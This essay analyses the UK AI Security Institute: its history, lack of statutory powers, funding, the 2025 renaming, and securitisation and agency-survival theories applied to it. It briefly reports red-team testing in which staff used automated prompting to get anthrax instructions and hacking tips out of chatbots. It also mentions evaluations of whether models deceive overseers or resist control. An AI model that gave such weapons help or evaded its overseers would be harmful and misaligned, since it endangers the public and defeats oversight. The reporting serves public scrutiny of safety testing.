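# The UK AI Security Institute and the recasting of AI safety as national security and economic growth

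## The Institute, its powers and the question about its survival

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. Its staff test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, for ways they could do serious harm, and report their findings to ministers. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed it in February 2025. Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, moved it to the centre of government almost at once. Ten other countries have founded similar bodies, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

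AISI is not a regulator and cannot order a company to hand over a model or stop one from going on sale. It therefore depends on the consent of the companies whose models it examines, as well as on government money. It is open to dispute whether ministers secured both by presenting the Institute as a matter of national security and economic growth, and what they gave up by doing so.

### What its staff do

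In May 2026 a New York Times article, which The Indian Express ran as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, described four of AISI's staff trying to get a recipe for anthrax out of a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first, but after they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, it produced a list of materials and equipment with step-by-step instructions. The four belong to AISI's red team, which attacks systems to find their weak points. The team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. It passes its results to the developer, which tries to fix the fault and reports back. AISI had by then found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. It had a staff of only about 100, recruited from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies.

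Some of this is pre-release testing, in which outsiders examine a model before its public release. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said in September 2026 that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in this way (LBC, *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*). In April 2026 Anthropic, another American developer, gave the Institute access to Claude Mythos, a model it was keeping from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. No other government organisation outside the United States had access, and AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

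The AI Security Institute also tests models already in circulation, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It reports on its website that two of the best open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

Besides testing, the staff develop and try out safeguards, award grants to outside researchers and maintain Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations. Several other national institutes use Inspect. The staff also work with foreign counterparts. Under a May 2026 agreement, announced in DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute share research findings and may exchange staff.

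Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that AISI's role was to build a body of evidence on AI risks that would inform government decisions, according to Parallel Parliament's copy of the parliamentary record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Most of the Institute's advice to ministers is not made public. One exception is the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the Institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), which the government released on 30 November 2026. They wrote that existing safety techniques had significant limitations and that, though they were still highly uncertain, AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham read their conclusion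 to a committee of MPs the same day and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

### From a taskforce to the Cabinet Office

AISI's forerunner was the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team that had been working since April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). Ministers later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023 and launched it on 2 November at the AI safety summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

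Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Starmer's government, renamed the Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 and put new emphasis on threats to the state and on crime. The OECD entry dates the change to January and attributes it to a broader mandate. DSIT's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, suggests a narrower one, since it lists subjects on which the Institute would not focus.

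On 21 July 2026, after a change of prime minister, Burnham's government published a written statement that broke up DSIT and divided its work among other departments. Markson (2026), in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*, reported that the changes were to take practical effect that day where possible. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and telecoms and online safety to the culture department. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI all went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. Burnham placed the core of the Cabinet Office, together with 10 Downing Street, in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet under the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo. The new office also has an AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 Taskforce, to run overall AI strategy. Narayan also works from the Cabinet Office,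 and Burnham gave him a seat at the Cabinet table.

On paper, AISI was now as close to the prime minister as a research body can be. In its official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, the government justified the transfer by the urgency of getting civil servants to adopt AI, and gave the new AI Taskforce the job of unlocking growth, prosperity and public sector transformation. This reasoning had little to do with dangerous models, and concern about AI risk rose to the top of Burnham's agenda only in the autumn. At the end of November, the footer of AISI's website still listed it as part of DSIT, four months after Burnham had abolished the department.

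### What ministers can do without Parliament

Each step in that history took only a ministerial announcement, because no Act of Parliament establishes AISI or sets out its powers. A prime minister founded it with a speech, a secretary of state renamed it with a press release and a written statement (Kyle, 2025), and a successor could close it or merge it into another body in the same way. Ministers also decide what it works on, and no Act requires it to report to Parliament. In September 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete to complain that its request to meet the Institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

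The same gap leaves AISI unable to compel companies to give it access to their models. Developers grant access voluntarily and may refuse without breaking any law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could change this. The weakness showed in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. Announcing that tests of the latest models had resumed, Narayan conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

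Ministers had promised to settle the Institute's status. Tech Monitor reported that in November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that a coming AI bill would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the Institute into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but do not run day to day. *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024) reports that he repeated the arm's-length promise to MPs or peers the next month.

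In June 2025, Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025) told the law firm's clients that AISI would receive £240 million "as it separates from the government to become an arm's length body", but the separation did not happen. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* coverage of the same settlement described AISI as a DSIT directorate. A later DSIT budget lists the Institute under the department's own spending up to 2029–30, though this is weaker evidence, since departments also fund arm's length bodies. In April 2026, Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) still placed AISI under the technology secretary, and three months later Burnham brought it closer to himself. His reorganisation moved some functions to arm's length, including recruitment, pensions and security vetting, but not AISI. Kyle had tied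 the Institute's independence to the bill, and the lawyers probably mistook his promise for a decision.

By then the promise was fading. In July 2025 an MP asked whether Kyle planned to give AISI statutory powers. His junior minister Feryal Clark replied without mentioning the Institute. She said that AI was the defining opportunity of the generation and that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

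### A growth plan and a missing law

Clark's answer cited the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which set the tone of British AI policy from January 2025. Kyle had announced the plan and promised a law in a single written statement on 26 July 2024, the UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), three weeks after Labour won a general election on a programme that put economic growth first. He appointed Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the state's agency for high-risk research, to write a plan for building up the AI sector and speeding the use of AI across the economy and public services. The plan was also to cover computing power and the recruitment of talent. Kyle quoted International Monetary Fund estimates that AI could in time raise British productivity by up to 1.5 per cent a year.

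The rest of the statement was about risk. Kyle said the government would legislate for the small number of companies that develop the most powerful models, give the Institute a statutory footing and a permanent remit, and open a consultation shortly.

Only the plan was delivered. Clifford's 50 recommendations came out in January 2025, and that June the government set aside about £2 billion to carry them out. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described the plan as one that put innovation at the centre and scarcely mentioned safety. Kyle said in a February 2025 statement that none of the prosperity he expected from the plan would be possible without mitigating the risks of AI. His argument made safety work a condition of growth, which gave a government with other priorities a reason to keep funding it.

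The law on the most powerful models had still not appeared in early December 2026. When Burnham warned that AI was approaching a tipping point, he promised to pass a bill on the cyber defences of essential services, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He asked AI developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

### The claim and the evidence for it

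Ministers could have closed the institute simply by announcing it, but it has outlasted two changes of prime minister and the abolition of its own department. One explanation is the way ministers presented it. Sunak introduced it as a safety body that would protect the public from the whole range of serious harms. According to LBC's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, he promised that it would look at "social harms like bias and misinformation" as well as the most extreme risks. From February 2025 ministers used two other framings. The security framing presents the institute's work as defence against crime and threats to the state, such as cyber-attacks, biological weapons and fraud. The growth framing presents it as giving businesses and public services the confidence to adopt AI, and so raising output.

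The claim examined here has two parts, and either could be true without the other. The first is that framing AI safety as national security and economic growth kept the Institute's funding and its access to unreleased models in place, when a body devoted to safety in general might have lost both. The second is that these framings narrowed the Institute's remit, drew attention away from societal harms (such as discrimination, manipulation, emotional dependence or job losses) and weakened the argument for binding rules, meaning legal duties on developers that a public authority can enforce.

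Theories of framing and of how public agencies protect themselves make predictions, but a correct prediction is weak evidence for a theory when a rival theory predicts the same thing. Speeches and press releases show what ministers told the public and when, but they are poor evidence of motive and sometimes of fact. For example, on the day Kyle's department listed what the Institute would not focus on, he said that the Institute's work "won't change".

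Budgets are harder evidence because an allocation has a size and a date, and the date can be compared with that of the name change. But they don't show the Treasury's reasons. In October 2026 the government promised AISI a further £120 million, days after governments and companies had taken websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in a common programming language, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Events like these would have helped the Institute even without the change of name.

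Access poses a similar problem, since AISI had it before its work was recast as security. In the spring of 2024 Michelle Donelan, Kyle's Conservative predecessor, told the Commons that the Institute was testing models both before and after deployment, according to Parallel Parliament. The new framing can at most have preserved access gained through the old one.

Comparing countries is the closest thing to an experiment on the effects of the framing. The American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropped "safety" from its name in the same year, while the Australian institute has kept it. With so few cases, though, it is hard to separate the effects of framing from those of wealth, politics and closeness to the developers. AISI's publications show which subjects its staff pursued after the change, but a 2025 paper may rest on work from 2024, and staff may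 not publish all of their work with the security agencies. The parliamentary record shows that no binding rules followed. It is harder to say whether the framing contributed, because the government also wanted to avoid scaring off American investment, which gave it a separate reason to wait.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | The Foundation Model Taskforce, AISI's forerunner, starts work |
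| 2 November 2023 | Sunak launches the AI Safety Institute at Bletchley Park |
| 26 July 2024 | Kyle commissions the Action Plan and promises the Institute a statutory footing |
| November 2024 | Kyle says a bill will make the Institute an arm's-length body |
| January 2025 | The AI Opportunities Action Plan appears, with 50 recommendations |
| 14 February 2025 | Kyle renames the body the AI Security Institute |
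| June 2025 | The Spending Review allots AISI £240 million; Osborne Clarke reports a separation from government that does not happen |
| July 2025 | Asked about statutory powers for AISI, Clark offers none |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gives AISI access to Claude Mythos |
| May 2026 | AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute agree to share research |
| 21 July 2026 | Burnham breaks up DSIT and moves AISI to the Cabinet Office |
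| September 2026 | The White House asks American developers to keep new models from AISI pending US reviews |
| October 2026 | AISI regains access after 17 days |
| 28 October 2026 | The Budget adds £120 million for AISI |
| 30 November 2026 | The government publishes the directors' letter; Burnham announces a Cabinet committee on AI |
| 9 December 2026 | Downing Street's chosen date for publishing a National Cyber Action Plan |

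## What theories of framing and of public agencies predict

A government that calls something a security problem gains more freedom in how it deals with it. In the 1990s, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other members of the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute developed a theory of this process, which they called securitisation, according to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025). It is the obvious theory to apply to an institute that ministers renamed from "safety" to "security", but it explains little about how a public body keeps its budget. Political scientists who study government agencies have thought more about that.

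### How an issue becomes a matter of security

In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, a 1995 chapter, Wæver treated "security" as a speech act, meaning that saying the word does something, as making a promise does. When someone who speaks for the state calls a development a security problem, the state claims a special right to use whatever means it needs to stop it. In this early version of the theory, a declaration by elites is enough to make something a security problem. Wæver had in mind only developments that threaten a state's independence so quickly or dramatically that, unless the state deals with them first, no other question will matter.

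The theory took its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. In this version, an actor argues that a threat to the survival of something valuable deserves priority and urgent action, and a "significant audience" then has to accept the argument. If the audience doesn't accept it, the actor has made only a "securitising move". An article on the theory, *WMD WMD WMD Securitisation Through Ritualised Incantation of Ambiguous Phrases*, notes that this requirement fits awkwardly with the original idea. A promise is complete once someone has spoken it, whereas convincing people is a consequence of speaking and may not happen.

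If words alone can recast an issue, renaming the institute was enough to recast AI safety. If an audience must also accept the new framing, a study of the British case has to establish which of the Treasury, MPs, the American government and the companies that own the models accepted it.

Acceptance allows what Buzan and Wæver, in a later definition quoted by Stritzel (2007), call "urgent and exceptional measures". A government might detain suspects without charge, or withhold from parliament what it would normally publish. AISI gained no new powers in 2025, and Parliament passed no emergency law on AI. Strictly, then, ministers made a securitising move, but no exceptional measures followed.

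Thierry Balzacq, another theorist of securitisation, drops the sharp line between normal and exceptional politics. He studies how officials use metaphors, analogies and policy tools to persuade an audience that a threat exists. His version suits AISI better because the instruments used there are ordinary, such as a budget line and joint work with the intelligence agencies. But it is harder to refute, since almost any speech about threats followed by almost any spending would fit it.

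### What the label brings and what it costs

Wæver applied his theory to the environment. After 1989, military strategists began describing pollution and climate change as security threats, partly, he thought, to stay relevant once the Cold War was over. He conceded that the label dramatises a problem, and quoted Buzan on its "enormous power" to mobilise people. He still advised against using it, for reasons that apply fairly well to AI.

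In the tradition Wæver describes, security concerns one side trying to impose its will on another, but environmental damage is mostly unintended. Calling it a security problem also invites a response from central government, particularly the military and intelligence services. Richard Moss, whom Wæver quotes, thought such a response unsuitable for most environmental problems. The security label encourages people to look for the danger abroad and overlook their own contribution to it.

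Applied to AI, this argument predicts fairly precisely which subjects a security framing will keep and which it will drop. Harms with an enemy behind them should stay, such as a terrorist seeking a recipe for a pathogen or a fraudster using a cloned voice. Unintended harms should fade from view, as when recruitment software marks down women's applications or a lonely person comes to depend on a chatbot. A powerful model from a Chinese company should attract more attention than a British department's use of AI to decide benefit claims. Loss of human control is harder to classify because it involves no foreign enemy, but a system that evaded its overseers would resemble an opponent closely enough for the vocabulary of defence to fit.

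The Copenhagen School generally preferred to take issues out of the security category, which its members called desecuritisation. According to E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*, the 1998 book accepts that security status gives an issue priority and mobilises people and resources, but holds that desecuritisation is preferable "in the abstract". Wæver's slogan was "less security, more politics!" He was thinking of the communist governments of Eastern Europe, which treated almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a threat, giving them a pretext to suppress it. Once an issue counts as a matter of survival, those in charge can present argument about it as a luxury. In a democracy the effect is milder, but one would expect more unpublished advice, fewer outside groups consulted and less patience with the slow process of making a law.

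Buzan preferred to treat environmental problems as part of economics because he wanted producers and consumers to count environmental damage among their costs. The growth framing makes safety work a service to companies that sell or adopt AI, without making them pay for the harm they do, so Buzan's argument doesn't support it.

### How agencies stay alive

Daniel Carpenter, an American political scientist, explains the power of public agencies by their reputations. In his studies of the US Food and Drug Administration and of older bodies such as the Post Office, he defines a reputation as a set of beliefs, which vary by audience, about what an agency can do that others cannot. Some audiences care whether the agency gets results and others whether its experts are competent. They may also care whether it follows proper procedure or behaves decently. Politicians tend to leave an agency alone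 when its admirers are numerous and varied, because they would lose support by attacking it.

AISI has unusually mixed audiences. The Treasury wants value for money, and developers want testers who understand their models and keep their secrets. American officials want an ally who will not obstruct American companies, and campaigners against discrimination want someone to examine the systems that sort job applicants and welfare claimants. When no single description pleases all of them, an agency that needs to survive will probably disappoint the audience that can hurt it least. Campaigners control neither the Institute's money nor its access to models. Carpenter's theory therefore predicts that societal harms will lose priority, even if nobody in government opposed studying them.

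An agency's interest in a reputation for unique skill supports the same prediction. Britain already has regulators for equality, data protection and online safety, but the Institute was the only British body testing whether frontier models could help someone make anthrax. An agency in that position has a reason to concentrate on what only it can do, whatever ministers call it.

Coalitions can also distort an agency's policies. Philip Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency founded in 1933, found that it won local support by giving established farming interests a say in its agricultural programme. The Authority survived, but those interests changed some of its policies to suit themselves. Selznick called this co-optation. The equivalent danger for AISI is that the companies and security agencies whose goodwill it needs will come to shape what it studies.

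A change of government makes adaptation urgent for a body like AISI. Labour ministers could have closed it as a Conservative project, and a civil servant who wanted to save it would have explained how it served their plans for growth. However, theories of agency survival mostly concern what officials do to protect their own organisations, and it was a secretary of state who recast the Institute's work in 2025. The theories apply directly only if the Institute's staff or its allies in the civil service helped to bring this about.

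### Two published criticisms

The strongest complaint about standards comes from Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is critical of the AI industry, and write mostly about the American military. They argue that talk of an arms race with China and of threats to human existence has let AI companies and "AI safety" groups redefine the terms of safety engineering, so defence systems may go into use under weaker standards.

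Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the analysis of technological risk, held that experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. Engineers can then design to a numerical limit. For example, industry grades protective equipment by four safety integrity levels, and a device at the highest level may fail at most one in 10,000 of the times it is needed, but AI has no comparable limit.

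Khlaaf and Myers West compare texts to show that some companies use old words in new senses. To an engineer, a safety case is a documented argument that a particular system in a particular setting meets a threshold already set. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to help define the target. The comparison is convincing, but Khlaaf and Myers West only argue, and do not demonstrate, that the new vocabulary lowers the standard of real equipment. Their best institutional example is Task Force Lima, a US Defense Department group that evaluated AI by its general capabilities and was replaced by a unit for rapid experimentation. It shows that a department adopted the approach, but not that a less safe weapon followed.

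The argument applies only partly to Britain. Khlaaf and Myers West mention AISI in passing, as an example of the same approach to evaluation, and object in general to ranking security threats above safety hazards, because each can cause the other. But much of their criticism concerns how the AI field used the word "safety" before any minister abandoned it. They also admire the strictness of military safety standards. A security framing that adopted those standards would hold AI to stricter requirements, so their objection is to people who invoke the urgency of defence without adopting its engineering standards. AISI can report a gap in a model's safeguards, but ministers have no public threshold for how large a gap is too large, and this was also true under the old name.

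Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, asks whether AISI has the qualities that political theorists expect of legitimate authority. He rates six arrangements for governing AI on a scale from strong to failing. He rates AISI adequate on accountability and subsidiarity (placing decisions at the lowest level that can handle them), and strained on legitimacy, resilience and protection from arbitrary power. He rates it failing on corrigibility, by which he means the power of outsiders to correct or stop an AI system.

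The facts behind these ratings, such as the lack of a statute and the removal of bias and discrimination from AISI's scope, are mostly solid. The claim that the narrower scope weakens its legitimacy is an inference, but a reasonable one, since people harmed by automated decisions now have less reason to regard the Institute as theirs. His lowest rating has nothing to do with security language, because AISI had no power to stop a model when it was called a safety institute either. Oddly, companies' voluntary commitments score better than AISI on corrigibility, because a company can at least correct its own models.

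Rost was the only rater, and he offers his findings as hypotheses. His six cases cannot show whether governance comes under strain because AI systems are becoming more capable or because the institutions are badly designed. He judges that nothing would replace AISI if it lost political support, but he does not predict that ministers would withdraw that support.

### The case for calling it security

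None of this shows that "security" is the wrong word. When a chatbot gives instructions for making anthrax, or a model finds flaws in software that banks and hospitals use, the danger is of a kind that defence and intelligence services have long dealt with. Wæver's definition covers it, at least when an attack is severe enough to stop a government from functioning. Judging whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon takes knowledge that the state keeps secret, so the institute needs to work closely with the security agencies. The institute is also so small that it can do only a few things well.

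On the Copenhagen School's account, a threat can be real even if calling it a security matter is a political choice. Wæver wrote that the label is both a choice and a description, so the choice may be a good one. E-International Relations also reports that some scholars question the school's readiness to dismiss the value of security.

This argument is persuasive as a reason to include cyber-attacks and biological weapons, but hardly anyone disputes including them. To justify leaving out discrimination or emotional dependence, one would also have to show that another body examines them in frontier models, or that they matter less.

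### Three readings of 2025

The February 2025 change has at least three plausible explanations. On the protection reading, ministers or officials chose the language of security and growth because they feared that a body devoted to safety in general would lose its funding or its access. On the continuity reading, AISI's staff were already working mainly on security, and the new name described that work. Rost offers some support for this, since he places a shift towards national security before the renaming, but he gives no details. On the alignment reading, ministers wanted to please Washington and pursue their own growth agenda, and the Institute survived because it could help with both.

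The timing of the name change fits the alignment reading but does not settle the matter, because an official who wanted to shield AISI from American hostility would have acted then too. In the same month, the American vice-president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and both Britain and the United States declined to sign the statement of the AI summit in Paris. A Politico report cited by Khlaaf and Myers West covered the change under a headline about Britain dancing to Vance's tune.

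The readings can overlap. A minister may have wanted to please Washington while his officials saw a chance to save the Institute. But the readings lead to different expectations because each explains the Institute's fortunes by a different cause. On the protection reading, they depend on the framing itself; on the continuity reading, on the quality and subject of the work; and on the alignment reading, on the interests of ministers.

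| Evidence | Protection reading | Continuity reading | Alignment reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Funding grows after February 2025, or holds while similar bodies lose theirs; ministers justify it by security and growth | Funding follows plans older than the name, with no break in 2025 | The large sums go to computing power and adoption; AISI's share depends on its use to that programme |
| Access to models | Developers keep sharing models although American politics has turned against safety work; ministers win back lost access with security arguments | Access depends on the testers' skill and on agreements from before the change | Access follows relations with Washington, however good the tests are |
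| Research topics | Much of the old work continues under new headings, including some on societal harms | Cyber-attacks, weapons and safeguards already dominate before 2025, and the mix barely changes | Work on bias and misinformation stops soon after the change; work that helps adoption grows |
| Legislation | Ministers still seek a statutory footing for AISI, or some other lasting guarantee | The fate of the bill has no connection with the name | Ministers postpone the bill and cite growth, investment or American objections |
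| Finding that would hurt the reading most | Ministers drop the promise of a statutory footing and put nothing in its place | Research topics change sharply after the new name | Ministers defend AISI at a real cost to growth or to relations with Washington |

All three readings predict that AISI would still exist and have a budget a year after the change, so its survival does little to distinguish them. Its research topics are the best test. If work on societal harms continued under another name, someone was probably protecting it. If AISI had never done much of that work, the new name was close to accurate. If the work stopped suddenly, especially on subjects Washington disliked, that would point to alignment with Washington.

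Legislation is another test of the protection reading, because an Act of Parliament is the most durable protection a public body can have. A minister whose main aim was to protect AISI from his successors had every reason to press for one. He might have held back for fear that a bill would lead developers to withdraw their models, but one would then expect him to seek a substitute, such as a multi-year funding settlement or a written guarantee of access.

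## What ministers said the Institute was for

Ministers decide what AISI works on, so their press releases and letters deserve more attention than such texts usually do. A new phrase may be an instruction to staff, or it may only be rhetoric. Seven official texts, dated from November 2023 to October 2026, are worth comparing on four points: the risks named, the risks ruled out, who was supposed to benefit, and the reason for spending money.

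### What "safety" meant in 2023

Michelle Donelan presented the Institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), to Parliament that November. Her officials listed four subjects for early evaluations: whether a model could help someone commit a cyber-crime or acquire a weapon, whether its safeguards would hold, whether it could deceive its overseers or resist their control, and how it affected society. The last included psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination. They expected the list to grow.

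At the end of the document, ministers defined "AI safety" and "AI security", both of which were in the Institute's scope. "AI safety" meant preventing almost any kind of harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, whether physical, psychological, social or economic. "AI security" meant protecting AI systems themselves from attacks, such as attempts to steal or disrupt them. Under these definitions, a terrorist getting a recipe for a pathogen from a chatbot is a safety problem.

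When Peter Kyle renamed the Institute, he used "security" to mean protecting the country from people who use AI against it. The 2023 definitions used the word differently, and under them the new name would have limited the staff largely to guarding models from hackers. Kyle moved a large part of what had been called "safety" under the new word and dropped the rest.

Officials made the growth argument from the start. They wrote that the Institute would pave the way for the adoption of advanced AI by making it safer, and they justified the investment by saying that Britain could not exploit AI's opportunities unless AI was developed safely. But they kept the promotion of AI out of the Institute's work. Besides its research, the Frontier AI Taskforce had looked for uses of AI in public services and tried to strengthen the country's AI capabilities. When its research team became the Institute,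 those two jobs stayed with policy officials in DSIT.

### A growth plan that kept the old name

Kyle took up the same argument after the 2024 election. According to the UK Parliament record, he promised to legislate and wanted the Institute "to enhance the safety of AI". He said the law would support growth by ending uncertainty for developers and giving the public and businesses more confidence.

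Matt Clifford's Action Plan, published in January 2025, was an independent report, although Kyle wrote its foreword and presented it to Parliament. Clifford referred to "the most significant risks" without naming any. He recommended that the government continue to support and enlarge the Institute, including its research on "societal resilience". His main reason was that AISI brought Britain influence abroad and needed steady investment to stay attractive to leading researchers. He separately recommended that it expand its grants for systemic AI safety research, to increase trust and adoption. The government agreed to support the Institute, and according to HTN's *AI Opportunities Action Plan to establish AI growth zones, unlock data assets* (2025), it intended to make AISI a statutory body by spring 2025.

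A month before the Institute was renamed, the main statement of Labour's growth policy for AI recommended maintaining and expanding research on society. This counts against the view that the growth framing led ministers to drop societal harms. Ministers first excluded topics when they adopted the language of security.

### From Paris to Munich

The occasion for the change was a week of diplomacy in February 2025, when governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. Most signed a declaration that referred to inclusive AI, digital divides and international governance, but Britain and the United States did not. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the American objection was ostensibly to excessive regulation, though many observers thought the references to inclusion had made it impossible for Donald Trump's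 administration to sign. Britain's refusal was more surprising. The government cited concerns about global governance and national security.

In a filmed interview reported by Brooksl for the broadcaster ITN, Kyle said that Britain had accepted the other agreements made in Paris and most of the main one, which in his view did not deal with the national security problems of the most advanced AI. That is at least consistent with his putting "security" in the Institute's name within days. It would also have been a convenient thing to say for a minister who did not want to sign something Washington disliked.

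Peter Kyle announced the Institute's new name on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of defence and foreign policy officials. In a statement released beforehand, quoted in Axios' *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (2025), he called AI a technology "we need to supercharge, not suppress". He began his speech (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*) with the wealth AI would bring and rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He then turned to hackers working for foreign states and to criminals who had stolen $25 million by imitating bank officials on a video call. He also assured developers that the Institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access".

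A DSIT press release the same day also announced an agreement with Anthropic. The risks it listed were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. All of these involve a human perpetrator, as one would expect from Wæver's argument about the security label. The list did not include loss of human control. In an article published before the speech, Meyer had concluded that the Institute no longer seemed to be working on that risk.

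A single press release was a poor guide to the Institute's remit, even on the day of the announcement. Kyle told the conference that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic" and that scientists at the Institute wanted to understand how it might happen. *The AI Security era has begun*, in the newsletter Transformer, quoted the Institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that he still took the problem seriously. Ten days later Kyle wrote to Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves".

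### "Won't change" and "will not focus on bias"

In its press release, DSIT said the Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", and Kyle said its work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if staff had not already been focusing on bias. Ministers seem to have noticed this problem, because the wording shifted over the following days.

In Munich, Kyle spoke of the exclusion as though it were already in place, saying that staff were "not deciding what counts as bias". On 24 February, Kyle (2025) returned to the future tense in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, writing that the Institute "will not focus" on such issues. In his written statement to Parliament that day, he said that its work "doesn't centre on" them and that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The wording on national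 security and crime changed in a similar way. DSIT had said that protecting the country from these would "become founding principles" of its approach to AI, but Kyle said in his written statement that they would "continue to be a driving principle".

Hogarth supported the claim of continuity, saying that the Institute had focused on security from the start. But there is good evidence that its remit was broader. Biased outputs and discrimination were on the 2023 list. In a 2024 progress report, the AI Safety Institute announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, was joining as a research director "to lead our societal impacts work". Meyer noted that it had also invited grant applications on societal risks. Societal impacts were therefore part of the Institute's work, even if few people worked on them.

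Still, bias is only one of the societal harms on the 2023 list. Kyle did not rule out research on manipulation, privacy or psychological harm, so the staff could have dropped bias and continued with the rest. Freedom of speech was not among the four subjects for evaluation in 2023, so the Institute lost nothing by ruling it out. The most likely purpose was to reassure people who suspected a "safety" body of wanting to police opinions.

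Taken literally, "won't change" was false. The same press release announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and Kyle told the Institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. The phrase may have been true as a rough description of most testers' daily work, but only the Institute's research can show whether it was.

Meyer had asked the government who would monitor bias but had received no reply by the time his article appeared. In the letter to Onwurah, Kyle said the excluded work would be covered by the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for discrimination, and by DSIT's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that AI systems are safe and responsible to use. This answers the charge that the government had stopped caring about discrimination. But Kyle didn't claim that either involved testing frontier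 models, so it is unclear whether anyone would check a model for discrimination before release.

Smaller changes to the Institute's website went further than the announcement. Politico, as quoted by Transformer, found that "societal impacts" had become "societal resilience" as a reason for evaluating models, and that references to "unequal outcomes" and harm to "individual welfare" had disappeared. Clifford had already written of "societal resilience" in January, so the phrase predated Munich, but it shifts attention from AI's effects on people to how well society withstands AI.

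The website had also given "public accountability" as a reason for evaluation. The staff replaced this with keeping the public "safe and secure", which removed the idea that evaluators answer to the public, though no minister had mentioned dropping accountability. The Institute's mission changed in a similar way. On its government web page, the AI Safety Institute had promised to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity", while the AI Security Institute promises to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks".

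### Security and growth in the same sentence

On 5 March 2025 the government opened the first grant programme under the new name. In the announcement, *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, officials said that security research would raise public confidence, which would lead more organisations to adopt AI, and that adoption would produce growth. The word "safety" had already returned in the description of the fund, which covered "AI security and safety challenges", including failures of AI systems in hospitals, banks and energy grids, which can happen without an attacker. Hogarth added human oversight and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend.

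Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor as technology secretary, put less emphasis on threats. A year after the Action Plan, *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* called the Institute's expertise a "huge advantage" that could make Britain a leader in AI standards and deployment. In another speech, reported in Caithness Business' *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, she rejected calls to pause AI development and cited the Institute as an example of the government's willingness to work in new ways. Her argument was closer to Clifford's about influence than to Kyle's about criminals.

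By October 2026 ministers had joined the security and growth framings. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) listed the additional money for AISI under the heading "AI Security" and began that section by saying that Britain would realise AI's economic opportunities only if it could withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". The Treasury also took AI's effect on jobs seriously, but gave research on it to a separate AI Economics Institute.

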